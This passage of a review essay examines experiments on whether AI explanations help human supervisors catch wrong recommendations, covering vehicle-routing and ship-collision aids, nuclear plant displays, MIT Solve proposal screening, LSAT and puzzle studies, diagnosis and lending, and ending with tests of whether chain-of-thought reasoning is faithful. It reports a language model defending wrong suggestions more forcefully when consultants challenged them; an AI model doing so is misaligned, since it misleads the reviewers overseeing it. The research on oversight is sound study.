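
fuller display: 0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.73 = 0.865

Both figures are higher than the Recommender's own 0.75. The fuller display adds four right choices in every 100 missions, nearly all of them good recommendations that students would otherwise have overruled. In practice missions without any recommender, the students were right about 83% of the time, so a student with the Recommender and the sparse display did about as well as a beginner working alone. The comparison is rough because the students were still learning during practice.

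The result depends heavily on how often the Recommender was wrong. If the students kept the same hit and correct rejection rates with a better system, those using the sparse display would start to lower its accuracy once it was right more than about 84% of the time. With the fuller display, the threshold is about 89%. In practice people overrule a better system less often, so these figures are not forecasts for a real control room. But they show that a display can make supervision more useful even if it doesn't help people catch more errors.

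### Why reasons help people accept more than they help them reject

The fuller display did help students tell good recommendations from bad ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates this ability from a general tendency to say yes. The ability is called sensitivity, *d′*, and the tendency is called the criterion, *c*:

*d′* = z(*h*) − z(1 − *r*)

*c* = −½ [z(*h*) + z(1 − *r*)]

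Here 1 − *r* is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means the person is better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and a more negative *c* means a stronger tendency to accept recommendations.

With the fuller display, sensitivity (*d′*) rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and *c* fell from −0.25 to −0.39, which indicates a stronger lean towards agreeing. Both changes raised the hit rate, but their effects on the correct rejection rate were opposite and almost cancelled out. If *c* had stayed the same, the gain in sensitivity would have raised correct rejections by about five percentage points.

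Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn that transparency may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice, but leaning towards agreement is sometimes right. If all errors are equally bad and the system is right a share *a* of the time, the best criterion for a supervisor is ln[(1 − *a*)/*a*]/*d′*. For the fuller display this is −0.51, so the students agreed less readily than they should have. If accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as bad as overruling a right one, the best criterion is about +0.56, and a supervisor should lean towards overruling. A ship's operator is closer to the second case, because the two errors may be a collision and a detour.

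The way errors appeared on the screen may explain some of the pattern. When the Recommender was right, the bars and the map usually agreed, and a student could confirm this quickly. To catch an overlooked condition, the student had to work out which symbols on the map lay on a vehicle's path and notice that one of them was missing from the graph. Finding a mistake also didn't prove that the recommendation was wrong, because in 10% of the missions with a right recommendation, the calculation contained a mistake too small to change the answer.

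The other likely reason is that people check less when they expect few errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment with a similar task, a fuller display raised the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.94 and kept people from overruling a less reliable system too often. But among participants with the fuller display, those with the more reliable system rejected a smaller share of its errors. If this holds in real control rooms, operators who have come to trust a system will make the least use of its reasons and will miss its remaining errors.

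In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its 14% gain in correct rejections, the software made a different kind of error. According to *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, it was wrong on three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. An operator who has that information and can see what the software considered only has to notice that the two do not match, which is easier than auditing a calculation. Krishnan's example of the doctor who knows about a patient's fall has the same structure. However, checking is also more worthwhile when three recommendations in eight are wrong, and the experiment does not show which of these explains the gain.

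However, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and less likely to reject the wrong ones.

### Confidence figures and advance instructions

Showing a system's confidence might direct an operator's attention to the doubtful decisions. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this by telling about half of their students on each mission whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Recommendations labelled "highly" confident were right 90% of the time, and those labelled "somewhat" confident 60%. Yet students who saw the labels did no better overall than students who didn't.

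Participants paid attention to the labels. They rejected 74% of the Recommender's wrong recommendations when it was only somewhat confident, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted fewer of its right recommendations when it was only somewhat confident (87%, compared with 91%). The labels changed how willing participants were to agree without making them better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The fuller display did not prevent this.

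Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast their result with an older study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots followed less of a system's bad advice about in-flight icing when they were shown how confident it was. When that system reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, so pilots did well simply by rejecting its advice. A recommendation that is right 60% of the time is still worth accepting unless the operator has found something wrong with it.

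Showing a decision aid's confidence in its recommendations did not help students in a simulated collision-avoidance task. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave 56 students an aid called Caskade, which recommended a turn to the left or right when another ship approached. Students had eight seconds to respond. Three quarters of the recommendations were correct, and half of the students saw a confidence percentage with each one. Those students followed 75% of all recommendations, compared with 72% in the other group, and 61% of the incorrect ones, compared with 51%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

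Caskade's confidence percentages also understated how much its reliability varied. It was wrong 41% of the time in the hardest encounters, where it showed 65% to 69% confidence, and never wrong in the easiest, where it showed 75% to 80%. Students may have been able to tell which encounters were hard without the percentages, since across both groups they followed 81% of recommendations in the easiest encounters and 64% in the hardest.

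In the other experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand that Caskade took into account the distance between the ships, the efficiency of the manoeuvre and the collision regulations. An earlier version had not taken the regulations into account, and students had often refused to turn left because they had learned to turn right and pass behind the other ship. This time, students followed 61% of correct recommendations to turn left. The paper gives the earlier rate as 48% in one place and 63% in another, so the improvement may be substantial or absent. It is also inconsistent about whether the ships passed at safer distances than before. Since Caskade had changed too, any improvement cannot be attributed to the explanation alone.

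These students were poor supervisors by the measure used here, because they could hardly tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They followed 72% of the right recommendations to turn and 68% of the wrong ones. If everyone who rejected a turn made the opposite one, the students chose the better turn about 67% of the time, while Caskade alone would have been right 87.5% of the time. Trust ratings accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often students followed the recommendations.

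### Letting operators choose, and leaving out the recommendation

People who skim reasons that are always on the screen might read them more carefully after asking for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using the vehicle task and a recommender that was right 80% of the time. Each student ran 50 missions with the sparse display, 50 with the fuller one and 50 with a choice between them.

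In the first experiment, 73 students chose the fuller display on 39% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. In the second, 88 students could open the fuller display with a click at any time. They did so on 43% of missions, but 21 of them never did and 12 always did. In both experiments, students were no more accurate when they had a choice than when the fuller display was fixed. A deployer that shows the reasons only on request should therefore expect that some operators will never ask for them.

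The second experiment also suggests that people have to learn to read such a display. During the first 50 missions, students with the fuller display did no better than students with the sparse one. In the last 50, they had a higher hit rate, were better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and decided faster. An operator who looks at the reasons only in an emergency might not benefit from them.

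Another idea is to show the analysis without a recommendation, so that people have to think for themselves. Buijsman's sepsis system, which suggests tests and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, works somewhat like this. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, ran the vehicle task with 142 students in three groups. One group saw no analysis, another saw the final scores as bars, and the third also saw how the software had calculated those scores. Everyone did 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without.

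Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. The analysis made a significant difference only when a recommendation came with it, raising accuracy to 91%. With the analysis alone, accuracy was 86%. Students checked the analysis slightly more carefully when they had no recommendation but still chose the right vehicle less often, which further weakens the case for leaving the recommendation out. When asked after each mission whether the analysis contained an error, they answered correctly 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one, a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter much.

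Those percentages are surprisingly high next to the 73% of wrong recommendations that students rejected in the 2024 experiment. The two figures measure different things, and Gegoff and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per mission. But they also required participants to judge explicitly whether the analysis was accurate, which the 2024 experiment did not. Perhaps requiring operators to look for an error would help them more than adding further explanation. None of these experiments compared the same display with and without that requirement.

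Students sometimes reached correct decisions faster with more information. Those who saw only the final scores took 19.9 seconds, while those who also saw the calculation took 15.7 seconds. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this difference to the simple symbols in the graph. Students who saw no analysis were fastest, at 14.2 seconds.

### Navigators and nuclear plant operators

Professionals took part in a few of the experiments. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, asked 34 navigators to interpret what an autonomous collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations. The layered displays, of the kind described earlier, came in four versions that gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs. In half the sets of situations that van de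 Merwe and colleagues had prepared for such tests, obstacles such as a buoy or another vessel limited where the ship could go.

The researchers measured the navigators' situation awareness, meaning how well they perceived what was going on, understood it and anticipated what would happen next. More transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. In complex traffic, it also kept the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning from getting worse. But the navigators took longer to comprehend the system's decisions when its reasoning was on the screen, and the researchers advise caution in time-critical uses. An operator who has 20 seconds to stop a turn might act too late, even with a better understanding of the system's decision.

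The experiment supports the claim that transparency helps navigators understand what the system is doing. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, goes further than this evidence and calls transparency an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision. Better understanding should help operators intervene, but the vehicle experiments give reason to test this separately.

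The most realistic study of supervision comes from the nuclear industry. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) describe three experiments in which licensed operators ran a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, the displays showed what the automatic controls of individual components were doing, with some of this information right beside the components. According to the review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations in the process and found the work less demanding. Their situation awareness improved when spoken messages gave both the failure and its cause, but not when they gave only the failure.

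In the third experiment, one automatic system started up the whole plant while the operators watched and stepped in if it stopped. Separate displays listed its past and current actions and any alerts. Transparency did not clearly help in this arrangement, which is closer to that of an autonomous ship. With the extra displays, operators handled faults no better, detected fewer deviations and checked the plant's condition less often. One plausible reason is that they spent time watching those displays instead of the plant. The review suggests that results depend partly on whether designers build the information into the displays people already use.

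Other experiments in the review fit that explanation only partly. Operators of uncrewed aircraft were more aware of the situation when the display showed the aircraft's past, present and projected flight path. But when a small robot reported that it saw an obstacle and would turn, adding "in order to avoid a collision" did not help the people supervising it, who presumably knew that already.

### What the pooled results add

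The review covers experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021. It reports that transparency has a promising effect on situation awareness and performance when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it, usually without extra workload. Only two of the 17 experiments found an increase in workload. Results for situation awareness were mixed and partly depended on the measure. In one experiment, transparency improved scores on a test of what people knew, but not their ratings of their own awareness.

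In 2023, Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis, which combines results into an average effect rather than counting and comparing them as a review of this kind does. According to Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, it found that transparency made people work faster and more accurately with automation and depend on it more. However, they call the effect on accuracy large in one passage and small to medium in another. In the second passage, they also call the effect on compliance medium to large, which would fit the results of the vehicle task, where people agreed more and were somewhat more accurate as a result.

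Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because with so few studies and such different tasks and displays, the average could easily hide a benefit from some displays and harm from others.

The evidence is more consistent for the vehicle task alone. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their own experiments on this task and found higher hit rates, faster decisions, lower workload and more trust with the fuller display, but no significant change in correct rejections. The central result is therefore fairly solid for this task, but all six experiments come from overlapping teams and used similar displays, so they provide little evidence about whether a different display would help people catch errors.

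### From frequent errors to rare ones

Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used students or other non-experts, as did all of the vehicle and Caskade experiments from 2024 and 2025. Sessions lasted from 45 minutes to two and a half hours, and participants usually found out at once whether they had been right. A professional may know better which parts of a calculation to doubt, but may also have watched the same system work well for years.

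The systems in these experiments were also wrong in between an eighth and three eighths of their recommendations, far more often than anyone would tolerate at sea. The reason is practical. If software makes one bad manoeuvre in a thousand, an operator has to supervise about 20,000 manoeuvres before the experimenter has 20 errors from which to estimate a correct rejection rate. Frequent errors keep people alert, so the 73% is probably too optimistic for an operator who has not seen a bad turn in months. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir describe the underlying problem as an automation conundrum, in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as the automation becomes more reliable.

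Most participants also had an easier job than a supervisor who watches and intervenes. They saw one proposal at a time and had to answer it, whereas an operator ashore must first notice that a decision needs attention. In earlier experiments with the vehicle task, a fuller display did not make up for high time pressure or a second task, both of which are likely when one person watches several ships.

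Finally, the reasons on the vehicle displays were always faithful. The experimenters programmed both the Recommender's mistakes and the graph that showed them, so a missing symbol meant that the Recommender had overlooked that condition. An operator who reads a neural network's written rationale cannot be sure that it reflects how the network reached its decision.

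## Experiments with people who review individual recommendations

People who review individual recommendations are among the supervisors best placed to use an explanation. A benefits officer who has to sign a refusal, or a doctor considering a suggested diagnosis, usually has minutes rather than seconds to decide, and can check the recommendation against the claimant's file or the patient's scan.

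Researchers distinguish over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation, from under-reliance, which means rejecting a right one. In the notation above, their rates are 1 − *r* and 1 − *h*. Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to measure either. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time.

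Older experiments found both failures. In a 2022 field experiment described by the HBS AI Institute, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters made less effort when the system helping them was more accurate. Schemmer and colleagues found that people ignored advice from an accurate system.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 applications to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, and 228 evaluators decided which should go on to the next round. Only 72 of the evaluators were Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were students and recent graduates, although press accounts call them all experienced.

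An application had to pass five criteria. Three were mostly factual, namely whether it had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge question and used technology. The other two required judging whether it was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. GPT-4, an OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones, scored every application on each criterion. It recommended passing the 20 that scored at least 75% on all five, a threshold the researchers call somewhat arbitrary.

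Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with only GPT-4's recommendation on each criterion, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Everyone could read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions. In the table's first column, "agreement" is coincidental, because evaluators made those decisions without seeing GPT-4's recommendations.

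| | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4, all proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 said fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 said fail on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| Share of proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The rationale made little difference overall, but it made people much more willing to reject a proposal on a matter of judgement. The small difference on factual criteria was not statistically significant. Experts were as easily swayed as students when GPT-4 recommended rejection. In an interview reported in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux said that experts looked harder for proof of the AI's suggestions but mostly agreed with them in the end.

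Agreement with a recommendation is only good if the recommendation is right, and the researchers' conclusions about whether the AI improved decisions have changed between versions of the study. In a supplementary analysis in the first version, evaluators who saw the bare recommendation chose better proposals, as rated by outside judges, than either of the other groups. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), instead reports that both AI conditions beat unaided screening and that rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the 2026 version, only the bare recommendation improved decisions.

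That latest version uses the judgement of four experts as its benchmark. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators given rationales passed fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected (false positives), but rejected "substantially" more that the experts thought should advance (false negatives). Neither account gives the error rates, so it is hard to tell whether the drop in false positives outweighed the rise in false negatives.

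All three versions analyse the same experiment, so the researchers must have changed the analysis, perhaps how they decided which choices were right. In every version, however, adding rationales made people agree with the recommendations more but did not improve their decisions.

Greater strictness alone could explain both changes in error, without any change in how well evaluators told good proposals from bad. Some extra strictness suited Solve, because it wanted to screen out more than half of the applications and unaided evaluators passed 68%. It would be much more worrying in a benefits office, where the corresponding error is refusing someone who is entitled to the money.

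The 2026 version attributes the harm to a loss of "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. According to Wright, the researchers think people read the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which explanations written by a language model raised reliance somewhat but had no substantial effect on accuracy, however persuasive they were.

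### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Written explanations can work better than this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people several kinds of support on two very different tasks, and the most effective kind differed between the tasks.

The first task used RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver finds the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Each of the study's 27 participants answered a puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

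| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation increased their confidence without improving their accuracy. They also appear to have relied on the AI too little. The screen showed that it had been right about 76% of the time, yet with its help they were right only about half the time. The more confident people were in their own first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's answer when it differed.

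In the next study, 100 participants worked in five groups of 20, and the AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. People without AI support got 24.6% right, and the four groups with support got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Cohen and colleagues also measured how often people rejected a wrong answer from the AI and found the right one. Those who saw a written explanation did so for 16.2% of the AI's errors, and those who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer did so for 37.5%.

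The first version of the paper emphasized this contrast and was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The revision is rightly more cautious. The differences in recovery across the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The written explanations and the probabilities came from different AI models, so the two groups did not face the same errors.

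The second task used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which ask people to reason about a short written argument. As before, each group had 20 people and the AI was right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
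| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee finding the right one among several, so recovery must replace *r* in the formula for supervised accuracy here. For the last group, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725. Only this group did clearly better than the AI would have done alone. The other three made the AI's answers worse on average.

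With these explanations, unlike the rationales at MIT Solve, people both agreed with the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong (recovery). The gain in accuracy is large and statistically significant. The evidence on recovery is less certain because the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, and one set may be a copying error. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

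### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

These differences may arise because people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against what they might gain. If the explanation makes checking easier than redoing the task, they use it to find errors. Otherwise they tend to accept the recommendation, and a well-written explanation may make them more comfortable doing so.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Vasconcelos gives the example of an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's work on a reading comprehension task by doing the task themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, both were equally hard, so people unsurprisingly accepted the AI's decision.

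A little arithmetic shows how the trade-off works. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *q* the chance that a check exposes a wrong one, and *L* the loss that catching it prevents. On average, a check is worth making if it costs less than

*p* × *q* × *L*

Suppose 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and each error that gets through gives the officer an hour of extra work later. If reading the explanation critically exposes half of the errors, it saves an average of up to 0.10 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes per recommendation, so an explanation that takes two minutes to check is worth checking. Redoing the whole case is not worthwhile if it takes 20 minutes, because even catching every error would save an average of only six minutes.

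If the system improves until 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the same check is worth only 18 seconds of the officer's time, and a rational officer stops reading. This would explain the behaviour of Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Bastani and Cachon's argument that organisations may find it harder and more costly to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable. The calculation also depends on who bears the loss *L*. A claimant may lose far more from a wrong refusal than an hour of the officer's time is worth, so checking can be well worth it for society even when it isn't for the officer.

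Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. According to SmarterArticles' summary, the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI. Mazes suit the theory well because checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is much easier than finding a route, whereas few decisions about benefits or patients are so much easier to check than to make.

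The other experiments are mostly consistent with this. An LSAT explanation refers to sentences that the reader can look up, whereas the reader has to translate a written description of a visual pattern back into shapes. At MIT Solve, the rationale increased agreement on matters of judgement, where there is little to look up, but not on factual criteria that evaluators could check, such as whether the application describes a prototype. Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion and gave a rationale, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. They may have found errors by looking, or they may have already disagreed and been looking for support.

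These results are not a clean test of the account, because the tasks differed in many other ways. Agreement on the factual criteria was already about 80% with the bare recommendation, which left less room for a rationale to raise it. The account also gives no reason to expect the language model's LSAT explanations to beat the experts', since readers could check both against the same passage. Participants rated the model's explanations as clearer (4.40 out of 5, against 3.70), so they may have been easier to use.

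De Jong and colleagues reduced over-reliance with partial explanations, which left people to complete the reasoning themselves. A theory based only on effort has trouble explaining this result, because finishing someone else's reasoning takes more effort than reading it. The result fits better with *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which argues that people mostly use mental shortcuts to decide and so do not engage with the reasons on the screen. The paper's remedy is "cognitive forcing", an interface design that makes people think, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Some of the MIT Solve evaluators asked for this too. But the 27 people in the puzzle study did answer first and still made poor use of a fairly accurate AI.

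Asking a system for more reasons is not a reliable way to check its recommendation. According to MIT Sloan, when consultants challenged a language model's suggestions on a business case, its replies defended the suggestions more forcefully, even when the suggestions were wrong. A reviewer who does this spends more effort and is exposed to more persuasion. Checking the recommendation against the original evidence, such as the file or the scan, is better.

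### Diagnosis and lending

If the effort of checking explanations matters, they should help people who know enough to judge them. A study in *Nature Medicine* partly supports this. Xu, Ghassemi, Daneshjou and colleagues gave non-experts and primary care providers images of skin disease with an AI's prediction and various kinds of explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts became more accurate, but largely by deferring to the AI. They trusted explanations written by a language model whether these were right or wrong, and found them more convincing when they were vague or generic. The AI's errors did not mislead the primary care providers.

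However, the clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation, even though they had the knowledge to judge one. They may have found nothing in the explanations that they couldn't see for themselves, in which case reading them was only a distraction.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that specialists did benefit from explanations. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's prediction alone and with an added explanation designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without melanoma, was significantly higher with the explanation. The improvement did not depend on how experienced they said they were. The two skin studies differ in both the doctors and the explanations, so they do not show which of these led to the different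 results. But a dermatologist who reads an explanation in familiar terms can look for the same signs in the image, which is the kind of easy check that the theory requires.

Some explanations affect what people want to do rather than what they believe. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants lent money with help from an AI that predicted default risk. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have earned the most. But when their own bonus depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance weakened when the explanations were purely financial, so it looks like wilful ignorance.

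Some students in the vehicle experiments never opened the fuller display, and a lender may also have a financial reason not to look at one. Regulators who want discrimination to be detected should not rely on people who profit when it goes unnoticed.

Seeing a suspicious reason doesn't necessarily lead people to correct the decisions that are wrong. In a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender than when they highlighted task-relevant information, but these overrides were no more accurate, according to the McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*. A system can use gender and still be right about a particular person. Comparing its results for men and women, as Krishnan suggests, is a better way to find bias than asking reviewers to spot it one case at a time.

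More encouragingly, explanations in Chan's second experiment improved decisions when they complemented information that the participant had and the AI lacked, such as the doctor's knowledge of a patient's fall. But participants undervalued the explanations, so people may neglect them in the cases where they could help most.

### Whether the trials tested poor explanations

Buijsman objects that such experiments test poor explanations and so reveal little about real understanding. The objection holds for the rationales at MIT Solve, which Lane and colleagues themselves describe as plausible narratives rather than insight into how GPT-4 works. Evaluators who read them had no access to the decision logic, so their errors are not evidence against giving people such access.

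These results are still evidence about a product that deployers can buy. According to Wright, vendors increasingly advertise their tools' explanations, and organisations use such tools to screen job candidates and assess funding applications. If the explanation is a fluent paragraph from a language model, the MIT Solve result is more relevant to the buyer than how well a hypothetical explanation that conveys real understanding might work.

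Better access to the decision logic would not necessarily have changed the results either. The displays in the vehicle experiments were faithful but did not raise the correct rejection rate. Nobody had established that the LSAT explanations were faithful, but they still helped people. A reader can check an argument about a passage against the passage, whatever produced the argument. A reviewer deciding whether one answer is right may therefore need a checkable argument more than a faithful one. However, an argument that had nothing to do with the computation would be little help in predicting how the system will handle the next case.

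It is also hard to judge from people's own reports whether they have understood an explanation. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study, people who read written explanations rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5 and recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors. The corresponding LSAT group gave a similar rating, 4.40, but recovered from 47.5%. A provider that used user satisfaction to show that its explanations work could not have distinguished between the two groups.

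The dermatologists' results are the best support for Buijsman here, because explanations designed for their profession improved their decisions. Results in the wider literature are mixed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. The interventions, which included explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. These counts are not a pooled estimate and do not separate the effect of explanations from that of other interface changes. Still, they make it hard to argue either that explanations never help or that adding one is a safe default.

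Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, who are the least able to tell a sound explanation from a plausible one. Professionals may do better, as the dermatologists did, though those at MIT Solve did not. A deployer can test its own reviewers by planting known errors among their cases, showing explanations for only half of the cases, and counting how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct recommendations they overrule in each half.

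## Tests of whether an explanation gives the system's real reasons

A benefits officer who wants to predict how a system will treat the next claim needs a faithful explanation, and how likely an explanation is to be faithful depends partly on its source. Engineers can use a model simple enough to read, apply a separate method that scores how much each input affected the decision of a model nobody can read, or have an AI model write out its reasoning. Only the readable model shows the officer the decision logic itself. Input scores and written reasoning describe that logic and can leave out or misstate what mattered.

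### Models simple enough to read

Suppose a benefits office uses points to decide which claims to investigate. A claim gets three points if the payslip does not match the tax record, two if the claimant changed bank accounts in the past month, and one if the form was late. The office investigates claims with four or more points. An official who sees a claim with five points can tell that they came from the payslip mismatch and the change of bank account, and that the office would not have investigated the claim if the claimant had kept the old account.

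Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, call this a "glass-box" model, one whose workings developers and experts in the field can understand directly. They add that a model's opacity depends on who is examining it. A developer with a week may be able to read a list of 2,000 rules, but an operator with 20 seconds cannot.

A readable model can still be wrong. A readable version of the pneumonia model would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, but the reader would have to know that asthma patients had received intensive care to see the danger. A readable model may also depend on an unreadable one. Jose and colleagues' planner is readable, but on a working ship such a planner would probably get its list of nearby vessels from a neural network. The display could then correctly show that the planner turned to port to avoid a fishing boat, even though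 the network had misclassified a wave as a boat.

### Scoring the inputs of a model nobody can read

Many after-the-fact methods give each input a score for its contribution to the output. One of the best known uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint effort among the participants. The program starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order:

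score of an input = average, over all orders, of (output after switching it − output before switching it)

Suppose the ship's software has two inputs. The first, *x*₁, is 1 if the radar reports a vessel to starboard, and the second, *x*₂, is 1 if the camera does. The output, from 0 to 1, is the strength of the case for turning to port. Both sensors now report a vessel, so the inputs are (1,1). The baseline is (0,0). System A multiplies the inputs (*x*₁·*x*₂), and system B averages them ((*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2).

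| Order of switching | A: radar adds | A: camera adds | B: radar adds | B: camera adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Camera first | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both systems output 1, and each sensor has a score of 0.5 in both. Then fog blocks the camera and *x*₂ drops to 0, so system A outputs 0 and system B outputs 0.5. If the ship turns at an output of 0.5 or above, it turns under B but holds its course under A. A supervisor who has seen only the scores cannot predict this difference.

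The scores are correct averages of what each system does, but averaging discards how the inputs work together. The rows for the separate orders show this, but ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders, so no supervisor could read them all. With many inputs, programs usually estimate the average from a sample, which adds some error.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1,0), a radar contact that the camera does not confirm, the camera's score is 1 in system A and 0.5 in system B. These scores do distinguish the systems, because they measure the effect of losing the camera's confirmation, which is what the supervisor wants to know about fog. Rerunning each system with the camera off and showing the result would be simpler still. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems, which found that interactive explanations contributed most to people's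 understanding but were used least. An operator at sea does not have time to change an input and look again, as a benefits officer does, but the software could run the most likely changes in advance.

Other methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Afroogh and colleagues argue that this cannot reveal the first model's decision logic. If the second model matched the first exactly, the first would already be readable and nobody would need the second. If it doesn't match, it is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. Even when the two models agree on past cases, they may rely on different information. For example, if claimants who change bank accounts nearly always send the form late too, the imitation can rely on late forms while the original relies on bank account changes. Their decisions would then differ only for claimants who do one without the other.

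Their argument is less convincing against narrower explanations. For example, "With the camera off, the ship would not have turned" can be exactly true of the original system without reproducing the rest of it, and anyone who can run the system can check it.

### Written reasoning and the hint test

Many AI models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, these steps can influence the answer, because the model processes them as it writes. But the model's input can also influence the answer without appearing in any of the steps.

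The hint test measures how often this happens with an influence that the researchers have planted:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
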